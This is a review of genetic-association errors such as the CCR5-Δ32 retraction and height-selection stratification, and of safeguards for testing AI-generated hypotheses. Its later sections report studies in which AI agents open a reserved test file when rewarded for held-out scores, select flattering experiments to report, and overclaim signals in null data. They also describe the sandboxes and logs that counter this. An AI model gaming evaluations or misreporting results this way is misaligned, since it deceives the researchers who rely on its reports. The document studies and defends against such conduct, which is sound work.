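CCR5-Δ32 is a deletion of 32 DNA letters in the gene CCR5, and people with two copies resist HIV infection. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose CCR5 genes he had edited to imitate the deletion's effect. Wei and Nielsen (2019), in *CCR5-∆32 is deleterious in the homozygous state in humans*, reported that people with two copies died at a 21% higher rate than others (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%, one-sided P = 0.009).

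The study used data from 409,693 UK Biobank participants of British ancestry and had no outside cohort. Its second line of evidence came from the same participants. If an allele has frequency p and does not affect survival, about p<sup>2</sup> of the population should have two copies, a pattern called Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium. The deletion's frequency was 11.6%, so about 5,500 participants should have had two copies. Fewer did, as would happen if some people with two copies had died before they could enroll. Only 20 of 5,932 other variants of similar frequency showed a larger shortage.

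Wei and Nielsen described this evidence as independent because it concerned deaths before enrollment rather than after. But both analyses relied on the same measurement of the same SNP, rs62625034, as a stand-in for the deletion. The comparison with other variants showed that the shortage was unusual, but not why. Geneticists normally treat such a shortage as a possible sign of a failed genotyping test, and the working group's 2007 checklist lists it as one.

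Maier, Akbari, Wei, Nielsen and two others identified the cause in *No statistical evidence for an effect of CCR5-∆32 on lifespan* (2020). By then, UK Biobank had sequenced part of the genome in some participants, so the researchers could check what the chip had recorded for 492 people whose sequences contained two copies of the deletion. They also checked a nearby SNP, rs113010081, that is closely correlated with the deletion.

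| Chip result for people with two copies | rs62625034 | rs113010081 |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 71.3% | 96.1% |
| One copy | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| No result | 17.3% | 0.6% |

The probe for rs62625034 targets a site inside the deletion. It still reacts to DNA with the deletion because the sequences are similar, but the match is imperfect and the test often fails. Among people without the deletion, only 2.9% had no result. This difference in missing data fully explained the shortage of people with two copies of the deletion.

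It does not fully explain the excess deaths. Chance may also have contributed, since few people with two copies died at any given age. If the deletion itself shortened life, two SNPs that both track it closely should show similar associations with survival, but the nearby SNP showed no significant association (P = 0.156). Maier and Akbari could not rule out an effect on survival, because their test had only 75% power to detect a 20% increase in mortality.

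Sean Harrison pointed out the discrepancy between the two SNPs on his blog in June 2019, the month the paper was published. Wei and Nielsen had passed over rs113010081 because 10.3% of participants had no result for it. Almost all of these people were tested with an earlier chip that did not include the SNP, and only 0.08% of results were missing on the main chip. Wei and Nielsen reported similar survival results for rs113010081 but did not show them.

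Testing more UK Biobank participants with the same probe would have reproduced the shortage. Other teams, including Jiang, Huang and colleagues (*Association between CCR5-Δ32 homozygosity and mortality in 37,650 participants*), looked for the effect elsewhere, but the original data were enough to expose the error.

Even a different technology can produce the same wrong answer. In September 2019 Wei and Nielsen reported a shortage of people with two copies of the deletion in a large public database of DNA sequences, which did not depend on the chip. The shortage came from slight contamination of the samples, because one or two fragments of another person's DNA could make the software record one copy of the deletion instead of two. Counting 59 people as having two copies, because almost all their fragments carried the deletion, removed a shortage of 5.4%. Wei and Nielsen retracted the original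 paper after seeing drafts of the new analyses.

### Natural selection on height

From 2012, a series of papers reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. Researchers built polygenic scores from the effects of many variants on height, as estimated by GIANT, a consortium that had pooled 79 studies covering 253,288 people. Average scores rose from south to north across Europe more steeply than random changes in allele frequencies could explain.

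The danger was population stratification. If northern Europeans are taller partly because of their environment, any allele that is more common in the north will appear to add a little to height. The bias at one SNP is tiny, but a polygenic score adds up many such biases in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out. Summed over 1,700 independent SNPs, a consistent bias is about 41 times (√1,700) as large relative to the random error as it is for a single SNP.

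Researchers knew about this danger and tried to replicate the result with data that should have been free of it. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, describe several attempts:

- One team re-estimated the effects of GIANT's 1,400 strongest associations by comparing siblings in 1,761 families. The estimates were consistent with GIANT's, but a sample this small could easily have missed a slight bias.
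- Another re-estimated the effects of 691 SNPs in 6,307 Sardinians, who again had low scores for height. However, the team had chosen the SNPs using GIANT. A biased study is more likely to select SNPs whose "tall" allele is common in the north, so the gradient can reappear even if the new estimates are accurate.
- A third used about 17,500 pairs of siblings both to choose the SNPs and to estimate their effects, and found the same gradient.

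The sibling study appeared to settle the matter. Its investigators released effect estimates in 2016, and another team used them to confirm a separate finding that height-increasing alleles had recently become more common in Britain. In November 2018 the investigators acknowledged that a software bug had left the released estimates strongly affected by population structure. They also said their original paper had not used these estimates.

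Berg and colleagues repeated the analyses with effects estimated in UK Biobank, mostly from about 337,000 unrelated people of British ancestry. They found weak or no evidence for selection. Many of the earlier papers had P-values below 10<sup>-5</sup>, whereas most of the new P-values were above 10<sup>-3</sup>. The corrected sibling data showed no consistent evidence of selection either.

To establish that GIANT was the biased source, Berg and colleagues examined where it disagreed with UK Biobank. GIANT's effect estimates tended to be more positive for alleles that are more common in Britain than in Tuscany. In the faulty sibling data, the evolutionarily older allele appeared to increase height at 1,201 of 1,642 selected SNPs, an oddity that could also be noticed without a second data set. In the corrected data, it did so at 851 of 1,699, almost exactly half.

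Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, independently reached similar conclusions, although some of them had worked on the earlier papers. They also deliberately reproduced the error by estimating effects in UK Biobank participants of all ancestries without correcting for ancestry. These estimates had the same bias as GIANT's.

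A more homogeneous sample seems to have helped more than better statistics. When Berg and colleagues analyzed recent changes in Britain using only participants of British ancestry, they found no trend, even without correcting for ancestry. When they included people of other European ancestries, some evidence of selection returned, even with a widely accepted correction. LD Score regression was supposed to separate genetic effects from stratification. It assumes that stratification is unrelated to how strongly a SNP correlates with its neighbors. Berg and colleagues showed that this assumption fails, so the method had given the earlier claim false support.

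Almost all of GIANT's associations with height were nevertheless real. Its effect estimates agreed closely with UK Biobank's, and its strongest SNPs tended to replicate. Even when Sohail and colleagues used only genome-wide significant SNPs, they still found a north–south difference, though a weaker one. The error was too small to matter for any single association, but it seriously distorted a conclusion that combined many of them.

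### Checks aimed at bias

In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, the working group recommended confirming notable SNPs with a second genotyping technology "because no technology is error-free". For their corrected study, Sebastiani and colleagues had an independent laboratory retest the top 28 SNPs in their model, and 99.7% of the results agreed. The working group also wanted researchers to inspect the raw signals for the most significant SNPs. Signals from people with zero, one and two copies of an allele should form three distinct clusters. In the CCR5 study, the clusters were less distinct for the faulty SNP than for its neighbor.

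Checking correlated neighboring SNPs takes even less work, because the data usually exist already. It would have raised doubts about the longevity and CCR5 findings before publication. However, it does not guard against stratification, because ancestry affects neighboring SNPs together.

Family-based comparisons address stratification directly, because full siblings share the same ancestry. However, they need many more participants, and some are more vulnerable to genotyping errors. Kraft and colleagues note that errors equally common in cases and controls do not create extra false positives in an ordinary case-control study but can do so in some family-based tests. Undetected errors can make it look as if parents pass on common alleles more often than expected.

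A negative control is a test that should find nothing, so a positive result reveals a bias. In the study by Rietveld and colleagues, the lactose tolerance variant that seemed to affect education served as a negative control. For the longevity study, a good negative control would have compared two groups of ordinary people, one tested with the centenarians' chip and the other with the controls' chip. Any SNP that differed strongly between them would have been suspect. Comparing the existing control groups with one another did not help, because a negative control works only if it goes through the step that introduces the error.

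Cohorts that differ in recruitment and measurement can expose errors that nobody thought to look for. How the cohorts differ matters more than how many there are, so randomly splitting one biobank adds little. GIANT combined 79 studies, but they shared the same European gradient in height and ancestry, and Sohail and colleagues suspect that some were too small to correct for it properly.

Kraft and colleagues describe another bias that different study designs can reduce. Many of GIANT's studies had recruited people with and without a particular disease. If a variant raises the risk of diabetes but has no effect on body weight, selecting participants by whether they have diabetes can create a false association between the variant and weight, because weight also affects the risk of diabetes. A second diabetes study could reproduce the association, but a study that recruited from the general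 population should not.

### Smaller effects within families

Comparisons between siblings have also changed estimates of how much some variants matter. In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, Howe and colleagues (2022) combined data on 178,086 siblings from 19 cohorts and compared effects estimated between siblings with the usual population estimates for 25 traits. The sibling estimates were about 10% smaller for height and roughly 50% smaller for educational attainment. They were also smaller for cognitive ability, depressive symptoms and smoking, but for most molecular traits, such as LDL cholesterol, the two sets of estimates were broadly similar.

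Stratification is only one reason for the difference. Parents' genes can affect the home they provide, so an allele may be associated with a child's schooling partly because of what the parents do. People also tend to choose partners who resemble them, which makes alleles with similar effects occur together more often than by chance. Both processes operate in most populations, so an ordinary replication will usually reproduce the larger estimate. The real effects of the variants that Rietveld and colleagues confirmed for educational attainment may be considerably smaller than the estimates from either of their samples.

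Howe and colleagues' sibling data also provided evidence of selection for greater height. The earlier claim may therefore have been partly right, although much of the evidence for it was faulty.

### From association to cause

An association that is due to neither chance nor bias may still not identify the causal variant. Kraft and colleagues call a marker a "passenger" if it is associated with a trait only because it is correlated with the causal variant. If a causal variant has an expected z-score of 10 and a passenger is correlated with it at an r<sup>2</sup> of 0.99, the passenger will have the higher z-score in about 31% of studies. With four times the sample size, this will still happen in about 16% of studies. If the two variants always occur together, no sample from that population can show which one is causal.

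Replication in people of similar ancestry does not reliably distinguish a causal variant from a non-causal variant correlated with it, because both replicate almost equally well. Populations with different patterns of linkage disequilibrium are more useful, especially those of African ancestry, in which fewer neighboring variants remain plausible candidates. Kraft and colleagues advise researchers to look for the causal variant only after the original association has been replicated exactly.

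Finding the right region does not identify the gene responsible. The one SNP that survived replication in the longevity study lies in a gene called TOMM40, but it is closely correlated with the variants that define the main forms of the neighboring gene APOE. Without earlier research on APOE, a reader could easily have concluded that TOMM40 affects lifespan.

Identifying the right gene also does not establish the mechanism. Researchers have linked the same SNP to lifespan, Alzheimer's disease and blood fats, so people with the favorable allele might live longer because they avoid dementia, because they avoid heart disease, or for some other reason. Larger studies of lifespan would estimate the association more precisely but would not distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to measure the intermediate steps or change the gene's activity in an experiment.

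## Testing AI-generated hypotheses in held-out data

An AI system that searches data for hypotheses can test far more ideas than are likely to be true, as geneticists could when they began to scan whole genomes. Its strongest results will therefore include flukes. The remedy can be much the same, which is to search in one set of data and check the results in another. Researchers have to keep the second set away from the AI system as well as from themselves. The procedure has five steps:

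1. Before the system starts, the researchers reserve data that it cannot reach. All of a person's records go on one side of the split.
2. The system generates hypotheses and tests them on the remaining data, with no limit on their number.
3. Software outside the system's control records every test, including the failures.
4. The researchers choose which claims to carry forward and freeze each one, including the direction of the effect, the population, the analysis and the threshold.
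5. They run each frozen analysis once in the reserved data and report every result.

The significance threshold for the final test in held-out data only has to correct for the number of hypotheses carried forward, as in a two-stage genome-wide study that analyzes its second-stage data separately. If the AI system tries 100,000 hypotheses and the researchers carry 40 forward, the threshold is 0.05 divided by 40, or 0.00125.

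As with candidate genes, one successful replication is weak evidence if the first threshold was lenient. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 hypotheses are true, every test has 80% power and the second test uses a threshold of 0.05. About 64 true claims pass both tests whether the first threshold is 0.001 or 0.05, but the number of false claims that pass rises from about 5 to about 250. Readers need the record of earlier tests to know which threshold was used first.

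### Enforcing the steps

Asking an AI system not to look at the reserved data is a weak safeguard. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, had the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs to improve a classifier, and told it where the reserved file was. Under ordinary instructions, none of 100 programs tried to open the file. When the instructions instead rewarded only the score on the reserved data and told the model to load any test data it could find, all 99 working programs opened the file. Sargsyan then ran the same programs in a sandbox, a closed environment in which the file did not exist, and none of them could read it. The experiment shows that the sandbox works, but not how often a model would cheat unprompted, because this model was following instructions.

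A similar barrier has worked with real genetic data. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NVAITC AI Scientist*, used an AI agent to run a genome-wide study of high blood pressure on the hospital records of 286,422 people in Taiwan. The agent never saw individual records, but sent requests to a separate program that ran the analyses and returned only summaries, such as counts and plots. This barrier was meant to protect patients' privacy, and the agent could make repeated requests. With held-out data, the program would also have to allow only one request per claim, because an agent that sees a summary after each attempt can adjust the next one to fit the data.

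The record of tests has to come from automatic logs, because finished papers reveal little about what a system tried. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper. Neither system trained its models on test data, but both chose which experiments to report using an internal score that favored good test results, even when training or validation results were weak. An AI auditor given only the finished papers detected such flaws with 51% accuracy, about chance, compared with 74% when it also had the logs and code.

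Freezing a claim before testing it means fixing the analysis as well as the wording. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents data from the same US health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no association. Both had to use defensible methods, but they could choose whom to include, how to weight the sample, which other variables to adjust for and how to define the outcome. Both succeeded, with the first reporting a P-value of 0.0006 and the second a P-value of 0.855. An agent with the same freedom in the held-out data could choose whether a claim appeared to replicate.

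The definition of the trait is also part of the analysis. In the study of high blood pressure, the agent first identified cases from blood pressure readings, while the hospital's geneticists used diagnosis codes and prescriptions. The two methods gave systematically different results, so the team revised the definition and ran the analysis again. Doing this is reasonable during exploration, but in the reserved data the rerun would have been a second attempt.

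Software can enforce the freeze. *SlowLab* (2026) tested how AI agents handle long experiments that they cannot undo. The researchers computed a hash, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, for each of 167 files. The final run could start only if every hash matched. This check did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the researchers recorded only afterwards.

Running the final test with fixed code is also safer than leaving it to the agent. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current agents may make subtle errors of inference even on well-defined hypothesis tests. But fixed code only helps if the test is valid. Sargsyan evaluated five proposed improvements to a classifier with two tests. The first treated overlapping subsets of the data as if they were independent, and gave three P-values below 0.0001. The second, a valid test on separate data, gave no P-value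 below 0.12. When there was no real difference, the first test gave P below 0.05 in 37% of trials and the second in 4.9%.

### Glyph

The closest trial of this procedure so far copied the design of a genome-wide study. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, looked for early signs of disease in the records of people who had had an abdominal CT scan. They used AI models that turn a scan, a radiologist's report or a set of laboratory results into a long list of numbers. These lists can predict disease well, but the individual numbers have no clear meaning. Holland and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, another kind of network, to re-express each list as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of the features matched something a doctor would recognize, such as a scarred liver or calcium in the arteries. The researchers call the features that predict disease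 "concepts". Nobody chose these concepts in advance, so in this sense the hypotheses came from the AI system.

The discovery data covered 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital. Holland and colleagues paired each of 4,285 features with each of 141 diseases diagnosed one to four years after the scan, giving 604,185 pairs. The Bonferroni threshold was 8.28 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, close to the genome-wide significance threshold. At this threshold, 4,463 associations linked a feature to a higher risk of disease. The researchers then kept the features fixed and tested these associations in three held-out cohorts. An association replicated if it had the same direction as in the discovery data and passed a 5% false discovery rate.

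| Held-out cohort | Patients | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients at Stanford's main hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

The Mayo Clinic figure leaves out associations based on laboratory results, because fewer than a third of the patients there had any on record.

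Chance cannot explain these rates. In the Stanford cohort, the false discovery rate of 5% corresponded to a P-value cutoff of about 0.035. If all 4,463 associations had been false, only about 77 would have met that cutoff with an effect in the original direction.

But there were far fewer than 4,463 separate findings. Seven concepts described low blood protein or anemia, for example, and many of the diseases were stages or complications of one another. The analysis also treated each scan as an independent observation, although many patients had several. At the Mayo Clinic, 14,199 scans came from 6,085 patients. Counting the same people repeatedly makes P-values too small, both at discovery and at replication.

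Most of the associations also failed a check for confounding. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, smoking and other characteristics, and for up to ten other concepts linked to the same disease, only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained in the discovery data. Fluid in the abdomen was associated with 68 diseases before adjustment and 14 afterwards. A scarred liver can cause both this fluid and liver cancer, so the fluid will predict liver cancer at any hospital without causing it. Such a sign may still help identify patients at risk, but replicating the association isn't evidence that the sign causes the disease. The adjustment wasn't fixed in advance either. The researchers selected the other concepts separately in each cohort, and the results were sensitive to a cutoff they chose by inspection.

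This design also could not test the effects of medical practices that all the cohorts shared. A doctor had ordered an abdominal CT scan for every patient, and "disease" meant that a hospital had entered a diagnosis code. Patients with abnormal scans usually get more tests, and more tests lead to more diagnoses. A concept could therefore predict a diagnosis at every hospital because doctors everywhere follow up the same findings. Holland and colleagues suspect a similar problem with two concepts based on heart tracings, which may only show that a doctor already thought the patient might have heart disease. Some patients may also have had the disease when they were scanned but received the code later. The model that processed the scans was trained on scans paired with diagnosis codes, so its features may partly reflect how hospitals assign those codes.

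Testing at another hospital can reveal associations that depend on how records are coded. A concept for metastatic cancer had 32 significant associations at discovery. Of these, 25 replicated in the other Stanford patients and 26 at the community hospital, but none did at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues think differences in coding are the likely reason. If the Mayo Clinic had used codes as Stanford did, the problem would have gone unnoticed. In a better test, clinicians would review the records against fixed criteria, or follow new patients on the same schedule regardless of their scan results.

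Despite these weaknesses, the concepts' associations replicated more often than those of markers from the medical literature. For 21 diseases, Holland and colleagues compared ten concepts with up to ten published markers, using the discovery data to choose both. In the other Stanford patients and the community hospital combined, 64.8% of the concepts' associations replicated, compared with 41.2% of the markers'. The comparison somewhat favors the concepts, because the researchers could only approximate some of the published markers with their data.

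### When the number of hypotheses is open-ended

Holland and colleagues could count their tests in advance, but a system that keeps proposing hypotheses has no final count, so researchers cannot divide 0.05 by the number of tests. One solution is to work in batches. The researchers fix a list of hypotheses, test all of them in the reserved data, and do not show the system any results until the batch is complete. The next batch needs new reserved data.

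Another solution is online false discovery control, which sets a threshold for each hypothesis as it arrives and limits the false discovery rate over the whole sequence. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and each discovery adds more, because a longer list of discoveries can contain more false ones without exceeding the same percentage.

Sargsyan uses a rule called LORD (levels based on recent discovery). The threshold for test number t is

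α<sub>t</sub> = γ<sub>t</sub> W<sub>0</sub> + (α − W<sub>0</sub>) × (the sum of γ<sub>t−τ</sub> over all earlier discoveries)

where α is the target false discovery rate, W<sub>0</sub> is the starting budget, and τ is the number of the test that produced an earlier discovery. The weights γ<sub>1</sub>, γ<sub>2</sub>, γ<sub>3</sub> and so on shrink steadily and never add up to more than 1. The starting budget therefore pays for smaller and smaller thresholds, while each discovery begins a new series of payments, the largest of which goes to the very next test.

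In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05 and W<sub>0</sub> is 0.005. The first five weights are about 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082 and 0.0070.

| Test | P-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.005 × 0.0535 = 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.005 × 0.0116 + 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.0025 | Not significant |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.005 × 0.0099 + 0.045 × 0.0116 = 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.005 × 0.0082 + 0.045 × (0.0099 + 0.0535) = 0.0029 | Not significant |
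| 5 | 0.14 | 0.005 × 0.0070 + 0.045 × (0.0082 + 0.0116) = 0.00093 | Not significant |

The second hypothesis would have passed at the usual 0.05 threshold, but it fails by a wide margin under LORD, even though the discovery just before it raised its threshold. If a system made no discoveries, its threshold would fall to about 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> by the hundredth test and 2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> by the thousandth.

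Sargsyan also simulated a sequence of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, and averaged the results of 100 runs. With a threshold of 0.05 for every test, 41% of the discoveries were false. With LORD, 1.1% were false, well below the 5% target, but power fell from 64% to 29%. The first two rows below give these results as approximate counts. The other two show what the simulation's assumptions imply for methods that need the number of tests in advance or all the P-values at once.

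| Rule | True effects found, out of 200 | False discoveries | Share of discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every test | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| LORD | 58 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% |
| Bonferroni for 2,000 tests | 41 | fewer than 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |

LORD does better than Bonferroni here but worse than Benjamini–Hochberg, because it determines whether to reject each hypothesis without using results from later tests. A team that can wait should therefore test its hypotheses in batches.

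LORD's guarantee also depends on each new test being independent of earlier decisions. This is hard to achieve when an AI system sees one result before proposing the next hypothesis, because it can gradually adapt to the peculiarities of the reserved data. Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own portion of the data, which leaves less data for each test. If a team reserves 25,000 cases and 25,000 controls and tests 50 hypotheses, each test gets 500 cases and 500 controls. For an allele with a frequency of 30% and an odds ratio of 1.2, this gives about 48% power at the 0.05 threshold, but only about 8% at a threshold of 0.001. Another method, the reusable holdout, adds random noise to its answers so that a system can query the same reserved data many times, but the noise makes each answer less precise.

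### When the model already knows the results

Restricting access to the reserved data does not help if an AI model learned about them in training. Language models train on scientific papers, including many that report results from UK Biobank. Suppose one of these papers reports an association that arose by chance, and a model trained on the paper later proposes the association as a hypothesis. If a team tests the association in UK Biobank, it will appear to be confirmed because the same data produced it. This can happen even if the model has never had access to participants' records.

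Luo and colleagues consider such contamination almost inevitable with existing data sets, so they invented a puzzle about sequences of symbols for their own experiments. A sandbox cannot prevent contamination, because a model can rebuild a public data set from a software library without opening the reserved file, as Sargsyan points out. None of the programs in the experiment did so.

The safest held-out data are data collected after the model's training ended, because the model cannot have learned results that did not yet exist. A growing biobank supplies such data with every release. If the system uses several models, the cutoff is the date when the last of them finished training. If the system can search the web, nobody should publish results from the new data before the test. The main disadvantage is the wait, which can be years for a disease that develops slowly.

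Private data are available sooner, but any results from them must also be private. Even if a hospital never releases its patients' records, a model can learn what the hospital's researchers found from their published papers.

A lockbox is a part of the data researchers do not touch until the work is finished. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used one in a study of how judges in a North Carolina county decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict the decisions from booking photographs, then used it to alter images of faces so that the predicted decision changed. People described the differences between the images, which led to two new hypotheses. One is that judges are less likely to jail defendants who look well-groomed, and the other is that the same holds for defendants with fuller faces.

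The researchers trained the algorithm on 22,696 cases and reported its results on 9,604 others. They kept a further 19,009 cases in a "lockbox", which they didn't analyze until a journal had accepted the paper. Ludwig and Mullainathan had run many models while writing it, and worried that they had unintentionally fitted their conclusions to the 9,604 cases they kept checking. The lockbox contained no one who appeared in the other cases. It included all 4,759 cases from the last six months of the study, when judges jailed 15% of defendants instead of about 23%, so it also tested whether the findings held as conditions changed. In the lockbox data, a few coefficients differed but the main findings were similar.

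Because the researchers opened the lockbox only after the journal had accepted the paper, the journal's decision could not depend on the result. But the lockbox cases came from the same county as the other cases, so they shared its court practices and its way of taking photographs. The sheriff's office had also posted the photographs and arrest records online. A lockbox stops researchers from fitting their analysis to the reserved data, but data posted online might already be in a language model's training data. The strongest test of such a model's hypotheses would use a lockbox of private data collected after its training ended.

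### The null run

Researchers can also measure how often their whole process produces a convincing result when there is nothing to find. In a null run, they apply the complete pipeline to data with no signal, which they can create, for example, by shuffling outcomes among participants. Dudbridge and Gusnanto did this for a genome-wide scan by labeling random people as cases. With AI-generated hypotheses, the run has to include every step, from proposing ideas to choosing which results to report.

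Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) show in *Phantom Evidence* why the choice of results matters. They measure the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which corresponds to power divided by threshold in the posterior-odds formula. In their illustrative example, a true claim produces a convincing result 90% of the time and a false claim 2% of the time, so the ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45.

Now suppose the system makes 20 independent attempts and reports only the best. If the claim is false, the probability that at least one attempt looks convincing is

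1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>20</sup> = 0.33

and the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.33, or about 2.7. (Kamitani and Shirakawa leave the 90% unchanged. Twenty attempts at a true claim would raise it to nearly 100%, which gives a ratio of 3.0.) If the prior odds are 1 to 10, one convincing result from a single attempt raises them to 4.5 to 1 in favor of the claim. The best of 20 attempts raises them only to about 1 to 4. A null run that made one attempt would find the 2% rate and miss the problem, whereas one that repeated the whole process would find the 33%.

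In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) tested four AI agents on simulated investment returns. For each sample, an agent received 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors, and had to judge whether its own forecasting model would beat a simple average of past returns. Liu rescaled the data and sometimes reversed their signs so that the agents could not easily recognize them. In 110 of the samples, there was nothing to predict. The agents still claimed that their models would beat the average in 16% to 44% of these samples, while a conventional test that corrected for the number of predictors gave false positives in 8%.

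Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if they could reject chance at the 5% level, allowing for everything they had tried. Their false-positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%, but they also missed many more real signals:

| Agent | Weak signals detected without the rule | Weak signals detected with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 6% |
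| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71% | 15% |

The same sentence affected the three agents very differently, so a team would need to test its own agent on data with a signal, as well as data without one, to know what it would miss. Leaving the decision to the agents also had no clear benefit, since Liu found that none was clearly better at detecting real signals than a conventional test with the same false-positive rate.

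The agents' conclusions also depended on what their instructions said about the likely result. On identical data, GPT-6.1 Terra reported success in 34% of samples when the instructions called a real signal very unlikely, and in 87% when they stated that prior research had found one. A model that has learned a claim from the literature may similarly be more likely to report that the data support it, which is another reason to fix the final test in advance.

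The data for a null run also need checking. Liu had generated some earlier samples by redrawing from a limited pool of real market movements. Some of the agents' models detected repeated sequences and used them to forecast the next value, so the supposedly unpredictable data were partly predictable. The number of runs also matters. Even if 20 null runs produce no false discoveries, the true rate could be as high as 14%, whereas 100 runs without one would put the upper limit at about 3%.

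A null run can reveal excessive searching, invalid tests and leaks between the exploratory and reserved data. It usually cannot reveal bias, because shuffling the outcomes also removes the associations that confounding and diagnostic coding create. If Holland and colleagues had shuffled the diagnoses among their patients, fluid in the abdomen would have stopped predicting liver cancer, but the association in the real data would have been just as misleading. To look for this bias, researchers need a negative control that keeps the real records. They could test the same concepts against a diagnosis that the concepts should not predict but that goes through the same coding system, such as injuries to passengers in car accidents.

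## When confirmation requires new experiments

Researchers can hold back data for confirmation only if the data already exist. Testing whether a drug protects cells in the eye, or helps patients keep their sight, usually requires a new experiment, and each experiment can test only a few such claims. This makes confirmation much harder to build into a study than it was in genetics.

### Why replication was cheap in genetics

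Geneticists could count their tests, because the genome has a limited number of common variants. They could also repeat a measurement almost exactly, since people keep the DNA they inherit and a chip reads the same SNPs in every laboratory. Other groups had often already genotyped people with the same disease, and consortia gave them a reason to share the results. Each additional test also cost very little. If a chip costs $40 and reads 500,000 SNPs, reading each SNP costs less than a hundredth of a cent per person.

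Few other kinds of research have all these advantages:

| | Genome-wide study | Study of an existing dataset | Cell experiment | Clinical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers count the tests? | Yes, about a million | Only if software logs every analysis | Rarely, because they can vary the cells, dose, timing and analysis | Yes, if they register the main outcome in advance |
| Is the measurement the same elsewhere? | Nearly | Often not, since hospitals code diagnoses differently | Often not, since cells and reagents vary | Only if every site follows one protocol |
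| Does a second sample exist? | Often | Sometimes | No, someone has to run the experiment again | Rarely, so they have to recruit new patients |
| What does one more test cost? | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Materials and days or weeks of work | Often years of work and a great deal of money |

A geneticist can check 40 associations instead of four by looking up 36 more rows in another group's results, but testing 40 drugs takes a cell biologist close to ten times as much work as testing four. Someone therefore has to choose which drugs to test, and that choice affects what the results mean.

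Others can't always check a result, even when the experiment is inexpensive to rerun. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 AI research systems, most of which work on computing problems, where rerunning an experiment is comparatively easy. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Ding and colleagues found claims easiest to audit where a program can check them, as when a proof assistant verifies every step of a mathematical proof, but no program can verify a claim about living cells in this way.

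### What Robin and Co-Scientist tested

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose biomedical hypotheses, Robin and Co-Scientist. Both teams tested some of their system's hypotheses in the laboratory.

Robin comes from FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco. In *Robin*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms of the disease and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs. It chose the strategy of helping cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked those too.

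The researchers tested the top five candidates (one was a pair of drugs), and Robin's analysis showed that a compound called Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake of fluorescent beads. Robin then proposed more drugs, of which the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. (FutureHouse's own announcement, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, gives ten drugs for the first round as well.)

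Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved uptake by human cells of this type, so there was good reason to expect the first success. The experiment partly repeated that work, and a second drug with the same target was reasonable to try. This makes the result more believable but less impressive as a discovery. The new part of the hypothesis was that such drugs might treat dry macular degeneration, which an experiment measuring how cultured cells take up beads cannot show.

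The size of the effect is also uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which signals come from single living cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions vary between people and between runs of the AI system. Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus, but this does not help if all ten make the same mistake. A second laboratory would need to decide how to analyze the data before repeating the experiment, because different choices could produce either result.

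The preprint does not report any replication by another laboratory. When the *Nature* version appeared, FutureHouse reported further validation in stem cells from the human retina. This helps check whether the result depends on one cell line, but not whether outsiders can repeat the work. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team acknowledges that ripasudil needs further validation before it can be considered a viable treatment.

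Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini models, depended more on people to choose what to test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used it to look for new uses for existing drugs against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and for ways to treat scarring of the liver. Experts reviewed its highest-ranked proposals and picked these for the laboratory:

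| Question | How experts chose | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia drugs | Oncologists picked from the top 30 | 5 | 3 |
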